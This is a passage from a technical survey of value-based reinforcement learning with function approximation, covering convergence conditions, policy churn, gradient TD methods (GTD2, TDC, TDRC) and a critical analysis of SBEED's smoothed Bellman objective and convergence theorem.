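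*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* instead puts a condition on the data. Let φ be the feature vector of a state and action. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the actions in the data, and Σ\*(w) the same average with the greedy actions for parameters w. In its corrected form, the theorem requires that, for some η > 0 and every w,

Σ ≥ 2(1 + η)γ²Σ\*(w)

where ≥ means that the difference of the two matrices is positive semidefinite. In other words, the data must cover the greedy actions of every possible parameter setting, and the required coverage grows with γ. Linear Q-learning then converges with probability one if a fixed policy gathers the data and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate.

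If the feature vectors have the same length for all actions, this condition can hold only for γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71. A table with two actions per state meets it only for γ below 1/2, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but far from necessary, and according to the paper, problems will seldom meet it in practice.

The same paper also proves that SARSA converges to a single point if the policy changes slowly enough as the parameters change and every action keeps a minimum probability. The update pulls the parameters towards the current policy's fixed point, which moves as the policy changes. The parameters catch up if that point moves more slowly than they approach it. The theorem doesn't cover Gordon's chattering example, because an ε-greedy policy changes abruptly. It also shows only that some safe degree of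 smoothness exists, and a policy that smooth may be far from greedy. The guarantee disappears as exploration fades and the policy approaches the greedy one.

For Q-learning without such restrictive conditions, the theorem of Liu and colleagues again guarantees only convergence to a bounded region. Like Gordon's region, it can contain both good and bad policies. The influence of the starting point fades as a power of time when the step sizes shrink like 1/t, and faster when they shrink more slowly.

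A convergent method can also restrict the approximator. In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026), each round of learning reconstructs a Q-function from its coefficients, applies the Bellman operator, and compresses the result back into coefficients by taking weighted averages. Reconstruction and compression must not increase the largest difference between two functions. The Bellman operator shrinks that difference by the factor γ, so the whole round does too, and it has a unique fixed point. Least-squares projection can increase this difference, which is how it could double the largest error in the example with estimates w and 2w.

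Wang's algorithms learn from one long run of a fixed policy that explores the whole state space. With high probability, the largest error in the final coefficients falls roughly as 1/√n after n steps. If the approximator changes Q\* by at most e when it compresses and reconstructs it, the fixed point is within e/(1 − γ) of Q\*, which is 100e for γ = 0.99. There may be infinitely many coefficients, but the difficulty of learning depends on how many of them behave differently. One of Wang's applications is a pretrained neural network in which only the output layer learns, so the learner is still linear.

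The fixed policy keeps the data from changing with the estimates. Young and Sutton note that fixing the distribution might also reduce the problems they found, but that the quality of the fixed policy can then limit what the agent learns.

### Policy churn in deep networks

Networks large enough to play Atari well also change their policies constantly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states whose greedy action changes in a single update, comparing the network before and after the update on states sampled from the agent's stored experience. Across 15 Atari games, an average update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 transitions. Over a full run of 10 million updates, the greedy action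 in an average state changes about a million times.

Even specialists underestimated how quickly the greedy action changes. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. This churn continues after the agent stops improving, at around 5% of states per update, so much of it doesn't make the policy better. It doesn't necessarily make the policy worse either, because in some states the choice of action has no effect, such as while a character is falling.

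To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the set-up at a time, on five games. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with full returns, so neither a changing distribution nor bootstrapping can be the main cause. Churn fell sharply only when they froze part of the network and left a linear approximator to learn. In a separate test, an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the others also reduced churn substantially, as one would expect if many flips occur between actions with nearly equal estimates. Most changes were not between equivalent actions, so duplicate actions don't explain the effect.

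Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear approximator in which each update affects all states. They doubt that churn is the oscillation Young and Sutton described. That oscillation depends on the approximator having too little capacity, whereas deeper and wider networks churned more.

Churn, the rapid change in the policy during training, may also help the agent explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but it still learned well in many games without these random actions. Performance sometimes fell when the random actions stayed but an older copy of the network, updated every 120,000 frames, chose the rest. When both the random actions and the rapid policy changes were removed, performance often collapsed. A changing policy can evidently take the place of random exploration. But the agent needs much less change than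 it gets, since refreshing the copy that chooses actions only about once every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit.

### How value churn and policy churn reinforce each other

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, use "churn" for any change in a network's output on data outside the current training batch. For a small step, the change in the estimate at x̄ caused by an update at x is approximately

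α δ(x) ∇Q(x̄)·∇Q(x)

where x and x̄ each stand for a state and action. In the example at the start of this section, the gradients for left and right were (1, 0) and (2, 1), and their product is 2. With a step size of 0.1 and a TD error of 0.2, going left therefore raised the estimate for right by 0.04, enough to flip the policy.

An actor-critic method has two networks that churn, and each affects the other. When the critic's estimates change in states outside the batch, so does the actor's training signal there. Changes in the actor's choices then alter the next actions used in the critic's targets. Tang and Berseth argue that these unintended changes can accumulate and amplify one another over many updates, which they call the chain effect. DQN has only one network, but churn in its values directly changes the greedy action. Proximal policy optimisation limits how far an update can usefully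 move the action probabilities in the current batch, but churn can exceed that limit in other states.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of data at each update and penalises the network for changing its outputs there. For a value network, the training loss becomes

L(w) + λ × average of [Q(x̄; w) − Q(x̄; w_prev)]²

where w_prev are the parameters before the previous update and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term penalises changes in the policy.

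CHAIN reduced churn in DoubleDQN, in proximal policy optimisation and in two actor-critic methods, and it usually improved returns. The gains were large for wide networks. When layers were four times the standard width, CHAIN raised the average return of proximal policy optimisation from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a simulated humanoid, over six runs of 10 million steps. CHAIN also helped in almost all the settings with a reduced learning rate, so smaller steps alone don't explain the improvement.

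The evidence that the two kinds of churn amplify each other is weaker. Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN on implicit Q-learning, a method for fixed data sets in which the policy network does not affect the value networks, so the loop cannot form. Penalising policy churn still raised the average score on five of six maze tasks and lowered it on the sixth, from 30.3 to 26.7. Reducing churn can therefore help even without the loop.

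These improvements are compatible with churn being useful for exploration. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and Schaul and colleagues found that exploration needs only a small part of the change that DQN produces. An agent that learns from a fixed data set doesn't explore, so churn can't help it in this way.

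## Learning values by true gradient descent on a Bellman error

One way to prevent divergence is to choose an objective that measures how badly the estimates violate the Bellman equation, and then to follow its whole gradient. Baird proposed this in the 1995 paper that contains his counterexample, under the name residual gradient. The method restores the term that TD learning leaves out:

w ← w + αδ[∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)]

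where δ is the TD error. In the two-state example with estimates w and 2w, the TD error at the first state is (2γ − 1)w and the bracket equals 1 − 2γ, so the update becomes

w ← [1 − α(2γ − 1)²]w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.936, compared with 1.08 for TD learning, so the estimates shrink towards 0 even if the second state never gets an update. Gradient descent also works on the spiral, where the mean squared Bellman error is proportional to the squared distance from the origin. Following its gradient therefore moves the estimates inwards along the curve. They approach their true value of 0, although w keeps falling forever.

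### Why one sample is not enough

The difficulty is that a learner sees TD errors, while the Bellman error is their average. Suppose state A has an estimate of 0 and leads with equal probability to B or C. The estimates for B and C are +1 and −1, the step earns no reward, and there is no discounting. The TD error is then +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average is 0, so the estimate for A is exactly right, but the mean squared TD error is 1. In general,

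E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

and a learner that minimises the left-hand side pays for the variance as well as for the Bellman error.

It can reduce that variance only by making its estimates worse. Suppose the episode ends after B with a reward of +1 and after C with a reward of −1, so that all three estimates above are correct. If the learner changes the estimates for B and C to c and −c, the squared TD errors in an episode add up to c² + (1 − c)². This sum is 1 at the true values, where c = 1, and falls to its minimum of 1/2 at c = 1/2. Gradient descent on the squared TD error therefore leads to estimates of +1/2 for B and −1/2 for C.

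The gradient of the squared Bellman error at a state is a product of two averages:

2E[δ] · E[γ∇V(s′; w) − ∇V(s; w)]

If the learner uses the same next state in both factors, it gets the average of a product instead. Patterson, White and White (2021) explain in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* that an unbiased estimate needs two independent samples of the next state and reward. This is the double-sampling problem. A simulator can return to A and sample again, but a robot usually can't return to exactly the same state. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the problem disappears because the TD error and the Bellman error are equal.

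### Replacing the second sample with a second function

An identity for the square of a number removes the need for a second sample:

x² = max over h of (2xh − h²)

It holds because 2xh − h² = x² − (x − h)², which is largest when h = x. For x = 3, the expression is 8 at h = 2, 9 at h = 3 and 8 at h = 4.

Now let x be the Bellman error at a state, and choose a separate h for each state. The mean squared Bellman error becomes

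max over h of E[2δh(s) − h(s)²]

The TD error is no longer squared, so a single transition gives an unbiased sample of the expression for any given h. At state A in the example, the two possible TD errors give 2h − h² and −2h − h². Their average is −h², whose maximum is 0, the correct value.

The learner can't store a separate h for every state, so it trains a second function h(s; θ) with parameters θ. The best h(s) is the Bellman error at s, so training h is ordinary regression, predicting the TD error from the state. The learner then updates w by gradient descent and θ by gradient ascent on the same expression. Dai and colleagues introduced this use of the identity in 2017, and SBEED later applied it to control.

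### The projected Bellman error

Restricting h to a set of functions H limits which errors it can detect. At least when H is a linear family, the maximum equals the mean square of the part of the Bellman error that H can represent, which is called the projected Bellman error. If H contains every function, the maximum is the mean square of the full Bellman error.

The classical version uses the same linear features φ for h as for the values. It then equals

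(b − Aw)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw)

where b − Aw is the average TD update, as before, and C is the average of φφᵀ. If A is invertible, the only minimum is at w = A⁻¹b, which is the TD fixed point. The gradient method and TD learning therefore have the same destination, but they approach it differently. If e is the distance vector from the fixed point to w, the average TD update is −Ae, which can point outwards when the data are off-policy. The average gradient update is −AᵀC⁻¹Ae, which has an inward component whatever the data.

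Restricting h can also improve the solution. Patterson and colleagues discuss a problem in which state A₁ leads to B and then a reward of 1, while A₂ leads to C and then a reward of 0. A₁ and A₂ are represented identically, so both get an estimate of 1/2. Without discounting, the correct values of B and C are 1 and 0. These give Bellman errors of +1/2 at A₁ and −1/2 at A₂, and minimising the full Bellman error reduces them by moving the estimates for B and C to 3/4 and 1/4. If h must also be the same at A₁ and A₂, the two errors cancel and the learner finds the correct values for B and C.

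The data from this problem look the same as data from a problem in which a single state A leads to B or C at random. In that second problem, the full Bellman error is smallest at the correct values. Two problems can therefore generate the same observations but have different best parameters under the full Bellman error, and the learner can't determine which parameters to aim for, however much data it has. Patterson and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving h only the inputs that the value function receives.

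But an h that is too restricted can miss large errors. In a 2011 example by Kolter, the features can represent the true values almost exactly, yet for some data distributions the minimum of the projected error is arbitrarily far from them. A slightly larger H solves this. So does emphatic weighting, which gives more weight to states that the evaluated policy would soon reach from the states in the data. Patterson and colleagues compared exact solutions on a 19-state random walk, using a million random combinations of features and policies. Weighting states by their frequency in the data consistently gave the largest value errors. The projected error with emphatic weighting did best overall, and the full Bellman error had no apparent advantage.

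### GTD2, TDC and TDRC

Three methods use h in slightly different ways. GTD2, a gradient temporal-difference method, follows the gradient directly:

w ← w + αh(s)[∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)]

θ ← θ + α[δ − h(s)]∇h(s; θ)

The first line is the residual gradient update with the predicted error h(s) in place of δ. The second line trains h to predict the TD error.

TDC, short for TD with gradient corrections, uses the observed TD error in one of the two places where h appears:

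w ← w + α[δ∇V(s; w) − γh(s)∇V(s′; w)]

The first term of the TDC update is the ordinary TD update. The second corrects for the effect of the same step on the target. TDC trains h the same way GTD2 does.

Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, introduced TDRC. It updates w as TDC does but keeps h small:

θ ← θ + α{[δ − h(s)]∇h(s; θ) − βθ}

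With β = 0, this is TDC. A very large β holds h near 0, which reduces the method to ordinary TD learning. Intermediate values bias h towards 0 but make it less noisy, and the bias vanishes as the estimates converge because the correct h is then 0. With off-policy data, all three methods also need importance weights, which these formulas omit.

The table shows the effect of each term in the two-state example. It gives the change in w, in units of αw, for γ = 0.9 and data from the first state only, after h has settled for the current w.

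| Method | Value of h | TD part | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | none | +0.80 | none | +0.80 |
| GTD2 | 0.80w | none | none | −0.64 |
| TDC | 0.80w | +0.80 | −1.44 | −0.64 |
| TDRC, β = 0.5 | 0.53w | +0.80 | −0.96 | −0.16 |
| TDRC, β = 1 | 0.40w | +0.80 | −0.72 | +0.08 |

A positive total makes w grow. Too much regularisation therefore brings back the divergence that the correction was meant to prevent.

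### From linear features to neural networks

The value functions that a neural network can represent form a curved surface, and projecting onto it is hard. In 2009, Maei and colleagues replaced the surface with the flat space that touches it at the current parameters. h is then a linear function whose features are the derivatives ∇V(s; w). These features change whenever w changes, so the gradient has to account for how the flat space changes too. This requires the product of the network's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) with a vector. Patterson and colleagues report that few people adopted the method.

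Their own generalised objective keeps H fixed as w changes. The second function can be a separate network or an extra output of the value network, and the formulas for GTD2, TDC and TDRC above apply unchanged. They need no second derivatives because θ does not depend on w. When the value function and h are both linear, the generalised objective reduces to the classical one.

Ghiassian and colleagues had already used an extra output in this way, as a heuristic. They let the error in h train only the weights of that output, so learning h could not degrade the features used for the values. For control, their method QRC (Q-learning with regularised corrections) uses the value of the best next action in the TD error and predicts a separate h for each action.

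### Which updates have a convergence proof

For linear approximators, Ghiassian and colleagues prove that TDC and TDRC converge with probability one to the TD fixed point. Their theorem allows h a step size of ηα, where α is the step size for w and η is a constant. It makes these assumptions:

- The step sizes α are at most 1 and shrink at the usual rate.
- The samples are independent, with bounded second moments, and the data-gathering policy sometimes takes every action that the evaluated policy might take.
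- The matrices C and A + βI are invertible.

If A is positive definite, as it is with on-policy data, no further conditions are needed. Otherwise, let S be the average of A and Aᵀ. The constant η must exceed minus the smallest eigenvalue of C⁻¹S, so that h learns fast enough to keep up with w. The penalty β must be below minus the largest eigenvalue of S⁻¹AAᵀ. In the two-state example, η must be above 0.8 and β must be below 0.8, so β = 0.5 is safe and β = 1 is not. The limit for β depends on the scale of the features, and making them ten times larger would raise it to 80.

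GTD2 also converges to the TD fixed point in the linear case, but its convergence with neural networks is much less settled. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that GTD2 with multi-step returns "should" converge to a local optimum because it is a standard saddle-point update, but they give no theorem. Such a theorem would have to account for h, the neural network trained to predict the TD error, which may itself stop at a poor solution. They also say that no convergence proof exists for nonlinear TDC. TDC treats h as if it already equalled the Bellman error, which is harmless in the linear case but may not be with a network. They list guarantees for their multi-step versions of TDC and TDRC as open work.

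Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write that gradient TD methods converge off-policy with nonlinear approximators. They add that they know of no proof that any of these methods reaches a global solution. The convergence claim is too broad if it includes TDC and TDRC, the versions that work best in practice.

The linear theorem also covers only a fixed policy. A and b change with the greedy policy when the target contains a maximum, as in QRC.

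### Slow learning and a second step size

Critics of gradient TD methods say that they learn slowly and are hard to tune. The linear case shows one reason for the slowness. With a single feature, C = 1 and A = 0.1, TD learning closes the gap to the fixed point at a rate of 0.1α per update, while the gradient update closes it at 0.01α. The other reason is that GTD2 relies on the predictions of h for its entire update of w, and those predictions are poor early in training.

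Ghiassian and colleagues tested the methods on small linear problems, with 200 runs of 3,000 steps each. GTD2 was generally the slowest. TDC was much faster, but noise in h hurt its performance on one problem. When they varied η from 1/64 to 64, TDC almost always did best with the smallest value, at which h barely moves from 0 and the method is nearly identical to TD learning. On Baird's counterexample, however, TDC needed η of at least 1. A practitioner who tunes η for speed on easy problems therefore removes the protection against divergence that TDC needs on harder ones.

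TDRC was meant to address both complaints. It used one step size for w and h and fixed β at 1. It performed well on every problem, including Baird's counterexample, while each competing method did noticeably worse on at least one problem. Results varied little for β between 0.1 and 6.4.

The results for control were mixed. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the linear TDC-based version of Q-learning failed to find a reasonable policy, and QRC matched ordinary Q-learning. With a neural network and ten updates from stored data per step, which makes the data more off-policy, QRC did better than Q-learning. On two games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the unregularised version clearly beat Q-learning over 30 runs. QRC with β = 1 fell between the two, and a smaller β did best. So β = 1 is a reasonable default, but the best value depends on the problem.

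### Longer returns

To pass reward information back over more than one state at a time, Elelimy and colleagues replaced the one-step TD error with the error of the TD(λ) target:

δ^λ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The update for w in TDC and TDRC becomes

w ← w + α{δ^λ∇V(s; w) − h(s)∇[V(s; w) + δ^λ]}

and h learns to predict δ^λ. With λ = 0, this is the earlier update.

Gradient PPO uses the method to train the critic in proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO normally computes its value targets once for each batch of experience and then holds them fixed. Gradient PPO differentiates through the targets, so it recomputes them at every update, from sequences of 32 steps. With parallel computation, it ran about as fast as PPO.

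The comparison covered four robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 30 random seeds per task. Gradient PPO clearly outperformed PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, and the two performed similarly on Walker and Hopper. Replacing TDRC with TDC or GTD2 made the results much worse. However, Elelimy and colleagues tuned Gradient PPO on these tasks, using five seeds per setting, and left PPO at its usual settings. The critic's step size was 0.003 in Gradient PPO and 0.0003 in PPO, so the gradient correction may not explain the whole difference.

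Their second algorithm, QRC(λ), learns from each transition as it arrives and stores none. Instead it keeps an eligibility trace, a fading sum of past gradients that lets each new TD error also update the estimates for earlier states. QRC(λ) outperformed StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, on all five MinAtar games, with 30 seeds each. It also beat Q(λ), its semi-gradient counterpart. Because Q(λ) had the same optimiser, initialisation and tuning procedure, this comparison is better evidence for the correction itself than the comparison with PPO.

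A later result weakens it. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) studied how to give each parameter its own changing step size when using traces, and proved that the step size has to go inside the trace, multiplying each gradient as the learner adds it. Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, can't do this exactly because it scales steps by past gradients of the loss, and with λ-returns those gradients contain TD errors that the agent hasn't yet seen. Their optimiser, FSD, instead uses the squared gradients of the value estimate, which are available immediately.

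With FSD, the gradient methods largely lost their advantage. On all seven MuJoCo tasks, with 30 seeds and 5 million steps each, a semi-gradient actor-critic did at least as well as one with a TDRC critic. On MinAtar, Q(λ) and QRC(λ) performed similarly, and both beat StreamQ in all five games. Elelimy and White suggest that FSD may have helped close the earlier gap. Some of the benefit of gradient corrections in deep networks may therefore have come from compensating for badly scaled steps.

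These benchmarks provide little evidence about protection from divergence, since the semi-gradient methods learned successfully on them. In addition, the actor-critic learns on-policy, where the off-policy term in Gallici and colleagues' stability criterion already has the sign needed for stability.

### Low Bellman error with inaccurate values

A more basic objection concerns the objective. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that the size of the Bellman error is a poor guide to the accuracy of the values. Let Δ be the value error, the estimate minus the true value. Apart from its sign, the Bellman error at a state and action is

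Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

Errors in the same direction therefore cancel. With γ = 0.99, if every estimate is too high by 100, the Bellman error is 1 everywhere. If each estimate is instead randomly too high or too low by 1, the average absolute Bellman error is also 1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that when the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

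When the data omit some transitions, a Bellman error of 0 on the data does not guarantee correct values. Suppose every reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain only one transition, from s₀ to s₁. Estimates of 99 for s₀ and 100 for s₁ give a Bellman error of 0 on the data, since 0.99 × 100 = 99, but both true values are 0. Any other pair in the same ratio fits equally well.

Full gradient descent can also make a correct estimate wrong here. If a table starts with 10 for s₀ and the correct 0 for s₁, TD learning lowers s₀ to 0 and leaves s₁ unchanged. The residual gradient method changes both and stops at 4.95 for s₀ and 5 for s₁.

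Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in standard benchmarks. They trained networks on a million on-policy transitions with three methods: direct minimisation of the Bellman error, an iterative method that holds its targets fixed for a while, and regression on full returns. Direct minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and regression on full returns had the highest, but ranking the methods by value error gave a different order. With off-policy data, direct minimisation reached Bellman errors near 0 on the data, but its value estimates for the same data were far off.

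They did not test GTD2 or TDRC, and the objection applies to those methods only in part. With linear features, GTD2 and TDRC have the same fixed point as TD learning, so they reach the same values whenever TD converges. Patterson and colleagues also bound the value error at the minimum of the projected error by a constant times the smallest error the approximator could achieve. The bound requires the discounted, projected transitions to shrink differences between representable value functions, which depends on how the objective weights the states. Neither the shared fixed point nor the bound makes up for transitions missing from the data.

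Of the two causes of misleading Bellman errors, missing transitions matter more for choosing actions. An error shared by every action leaves the greedy policy unchanged. But if the data lack the transitions that follow one action, the estimate of that action's value can be too high by any amount even when the Bellman error is 0, and the greedy policy may then choose that action every time.

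## SBEED: a convergent algorithm for finding a policy with neural networks

The guarantees for gradient TD methods cover a fixed policy. In control, the maximum over actions makes the objective non-differentiable at some points. Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017) extended gradient descent to control in *SBEED* by smoothing the maximum. Their algorithm, smoothed Bellman error embedding, trains a value network and a policy network on one objective. They believe its convergence guarantee is the first for general nonlinear approximators, and say that earlier proofs either assumed a linear approximator or covered only policy evaluation.

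### Smoothing the maximum

Let q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where R is the expected reward. The ordinary Bellman operator for control takes the largest q(s, a) in each state. SBEED adds a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy:

H(π, s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions a

The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and log|A| if it chooses uniformly among |A| actions. The smoothed operator finds the best compromise between value and entropy:

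(T_λV)(s) = max over π of {Σ π(a|s)q(s, a) + λH(π, s)} = λ log Σ exp(q(s, a)/λ)

The weight λ is unrelated to the λ in TD(λ). The policy that achieves this maximum takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/λ).

In the earlier example with two actions, one update raised the estimate for left from 1.00 to 1.02 and the estimate for right from 0.99 to 1.03, which reversed the greedy policy. With the smoothed policy, the same update lowers the probability of going left from 73% to 27% when λ = 0.01, but only from 52.5% to 47.5% when λ = 0.1.

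T_λ is still a contraction with factor γ, because the log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in any q(s, a). It therefore has a unique fixed point, V\*_λ. But this is not the optimal value function. The log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by up to λ log|A|, and that excess can recur at every step, so

0 ≤ V\*_λ(s) − V\*(s) ≤ λ log|A|/(1 − γ)

With λ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1.39. The gap between the smoothed and unsmoothed optimal values is this large if all four actions are always equally good, but the smoothed policy then loses no return. In general, the smoothed policy's actual return equals V\*_λ minus the entropy bonuses, so it falls short of the optimum by at most the same amount.

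With continuous actions, the largest possible entropy replaces log|A|. It is finite only if something limits how widely the policy can spread its actions.

Dai and colleagues did not invent this operator. Others had derived it for different purposes, such as encouraging exploration.

### One equation for the values and the policy

Taking the logarithm of the smoothed policy's probabilities gives an equation that links the policy to the values:

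V(s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(a|s), for every state s and action a

With q-values of 1.00 and 0.99 and λ = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The last term is larger for the less likely action. It adds 0.0031 for the first action and 0.0131 for the second, which exactly offsets the difference in q-values, so both sides equal 1.0031 for both actions.

Conversely, if V and π satisfy the equation for every state and action, V must equal the log-sum-exp in every state, because the probabilities sum to 1. V is then the fixed point V\*_λ, and π is its smoothed policy. A learner can therefore find the values and the policy together by reducing violations of this equation.

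The usual Bellman equation for a policy averages over the actions that policy would take, so data from another policy need importance weights. The consistency equation holds for each action separately. A transition from an old version of the agent or a human demonstrator can test it without any weighting. The same is true over k steps, for any sequence of actions:

V(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ)) + γᵏV(sₖ)], with the sum over t from 0 to k − 1

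The learner still can't directly test an action that is missing from the data. SBEED's theory assumes that the policy used to collect the data gives every action a positive probability.

### From a squared error to a min-max problem

SBEED minimises the mean squared violation of the consistency equation. A single transition gives the sampled target

y = r + γV(s′) − λ log π(a|s)

and the average of y over next states should equal V(s). Squaring y − V(s) directly would bring back the double-sampling problem, so Dai and colleagues use the same identity as before, with a second function h(s, a):

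min over V and π, max over h, of E[2h(s, a)(y − V(s)) − h(s, a)²]

The best h(s, a) is the average violation at s and a. They then define ρ(s, a) = V(s) + h(s, a), which makes ρ a prediction of the target itself. This turns the objective into a difference of two squared errors, and they put a weight η between 0 and 1 on the second:

L_η = E[(y − V(s))²] − ηE[(y − ρ(s, a))²]

The first term contains the variance of the target as well as the squared violation. If ρ is exact, the expectation in the second term equals that variance, so setting η = 1 removes it. Setting η = 0 leaves all of it in and gives path consistency learning (PCL), which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017. PCL has the right objective when the environment is deterministic, but random transitions bias it.

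In the earlier example with three states, A leads at random to B, worth +1, or to C, worth −1. If the estimates for B and C are c and −c and ρ is exact, the objective for an episode is

(1 − η)c² + (1 − c)²

which is smallest at c = 1/(2 − η). The learned value of B is 1/2 for η = 0, 2/3 for η = 0.5, and the correct 1 for η = 1.

A smaller η can still work better in practice, because ρ is a learned approximation and a larger η gives its errors more influence on the updates.

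### The algorithm

In its online form, SBEED works as follows:

1. Initialise V, π and ρ, along with a behaviour policy that will gather the data.
2. Follow the behaviour policy for a while and add the transitions to a store.
3. Hold V and π fixed, and fit ρ to the targets y by regression on the stored data.
4. Reduce the step size, in proportion to 1/j at the jth update.
5. Use the stored transitions and the new ρ to estimate the gradients for V and π.
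6. Update V and π, then repeat from step 3 for a set number of updates.
7. Make the current policy the new behaviour policy and go back to step 2.

With ordinary gradient steps, the updates in step 6 are

w_V ← w_V + α{[y − V(s)][∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)] + ηγ[y − ρ(s, a)]∇V(s′)}

w_π ← w_π + αλ[(1 − η)y + ηρ(s, a) − V(s)]∇log π(a|s)

For η = 0, the first line is the residual gradient update with the smoothed target. For η = 1, it simplifies to the TDC update, with ρ − V as the predicted error. The second line makes an action more likely when its target is above V(s) and less likely when the target is below. As an action becomes more likely, the term −λ log π(a|s) shrinks and lowers the action's target, which stops the policy from becoming deterministic.

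Step 6 can also use a different measure of distance between the old and new parameters. For the policy, Dai and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. The update then resembles trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### What the convergence theorem proves

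The theorem covers a simpler procedure. The data are fixed, the learner solves the regression for the second function exactly before every update, and V and π take ordinary gradient steps. The analysis uses η = 1. Let ℓ(w) be the objective on the fixed data after maximising over h, with w containing the parameters of both V and π. The learner takes N steps of size

ζ = min{1/K, D′/(σ√N)}

where K measures the smoothness of ℓ, σ² bounds the variance of the estimated gradient, and D′ is any positive number. It then picks one of its N parameter vectors at random. Theorem 5 of SBEED gives the bound

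E‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ KD²/N + (D′ + D/D′)σ/√N

with D² = 2[ℓ(w₁) − min ℓ]/K, where w₁ is the starting point.

The result comes from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. If the objective is smooth, each small step lowers it by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, apart from the effect of noise. The total decrease can't exceed ℓ(w₁) − min ℓ, so the squared gradient can't stay large on average.

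Dai and colleagues state the smoothness condition incorrectly. They require ℓ to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K times the distance the parameters move, whereas Ghadimi and Lan require this of the gradient of ℓ. The function |w| shows why the difference matters. It is Lipschitz, but its gradient is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so small steps of fixed length can jump back and forth across the minimum without the gradient shrinking. The slides *SBEED (out of the Deadly Triad)*, by Dai, Shaw and colleagues, give the correct condition.

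The constants also need correcting. Substituting the step size into the theorem of Ghadimi and Lan gives

E‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ K²D²/N + K(D′ + D²/D′)σ/√N

so the version in SBEED lacks a factor of K and a square on one D. For K = 10 and D = D′ = σ = 1, the corrected bound is ten times the printed one. It is 0.21 after 10,000 updates and about 0.02 after a million. The rate is the same in both versions, with a hundred times as many updates eventually needed for a tenfold improvement.

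Even the correct smoothness condition is hard for a neural network to satisfy. For the network V(s) = w₁tanh(w₂s), the curvature of the squared error with respect to w₂ can grow like w₁², so no single K works for all parameters. Networks with rectified linear units also have kinks, where the gradient can jump. A smooth network can satisfy the condition in a bounded region of parameter space, but the theorem does not guarantee that the parameters stay in one.

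A small gradient doesn't imply a good solution either. If w₁ = w₂ = 0 in that network, V is 0 in every state and both of its derivatives are 0. If the policy's preferences for each action are built the same way, with their weights also 0, the policy is uniformly random and its gradient is 0 too. These weights are therefore a stationary point of ℓ whatever the rewards. Noise would normally push the parameters away from this point, but the theorem doesn't rule out this point or poor local minima.

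The random choice of parameters matters more in the online algorithm, where step sizes are proportional to 1/j. Under Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, all N parameter vectors are equally likely to be chosen if the steps are constant, but early ones are more likely if the steps shrink like 1/j. In a run of a million updates, about half the probability then falls on roughly the first thousand, and the bound on the squared gradient shrinks only like 1/log N.

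### When the second function is also a network

Solving the regression exactly is realistic if h or ρ is linear in its parameters, because the problem is then ordinary least squares. With a neural network, training may stop before it reaches the best fit. The best fit may also jump from one solution to another as V changes, which puts a kink in ℓ.

For this case, Dai and colleagues describe a variant that updates all three networks with small gradient steps, whose sizes shrink at different rates. They cite general results on learning at two speeds and conclude that the parameters converge to a local Nash equilibrium as training continues indefinitely. They omit the proof and don't say how fast the parameters converge. Their definition of this equilibrium requires only that the gradients for all three networks be zero.

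That definition can admit any policy. In the form of the objective with h, let h = θ₁tanh(θ₂x), where x is a number that encodes the state and action. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, h and its gradient with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are 0 everywhere. The gradients for V and π are also 0, because each contains h as a factor. Every value function and every policy then satisfies the definition, however large the Bellman errors are. Noise would probably move the learner away from this point as well, but an equilibrium in this sense is not evidence that the learner has solved the Bellman equation.

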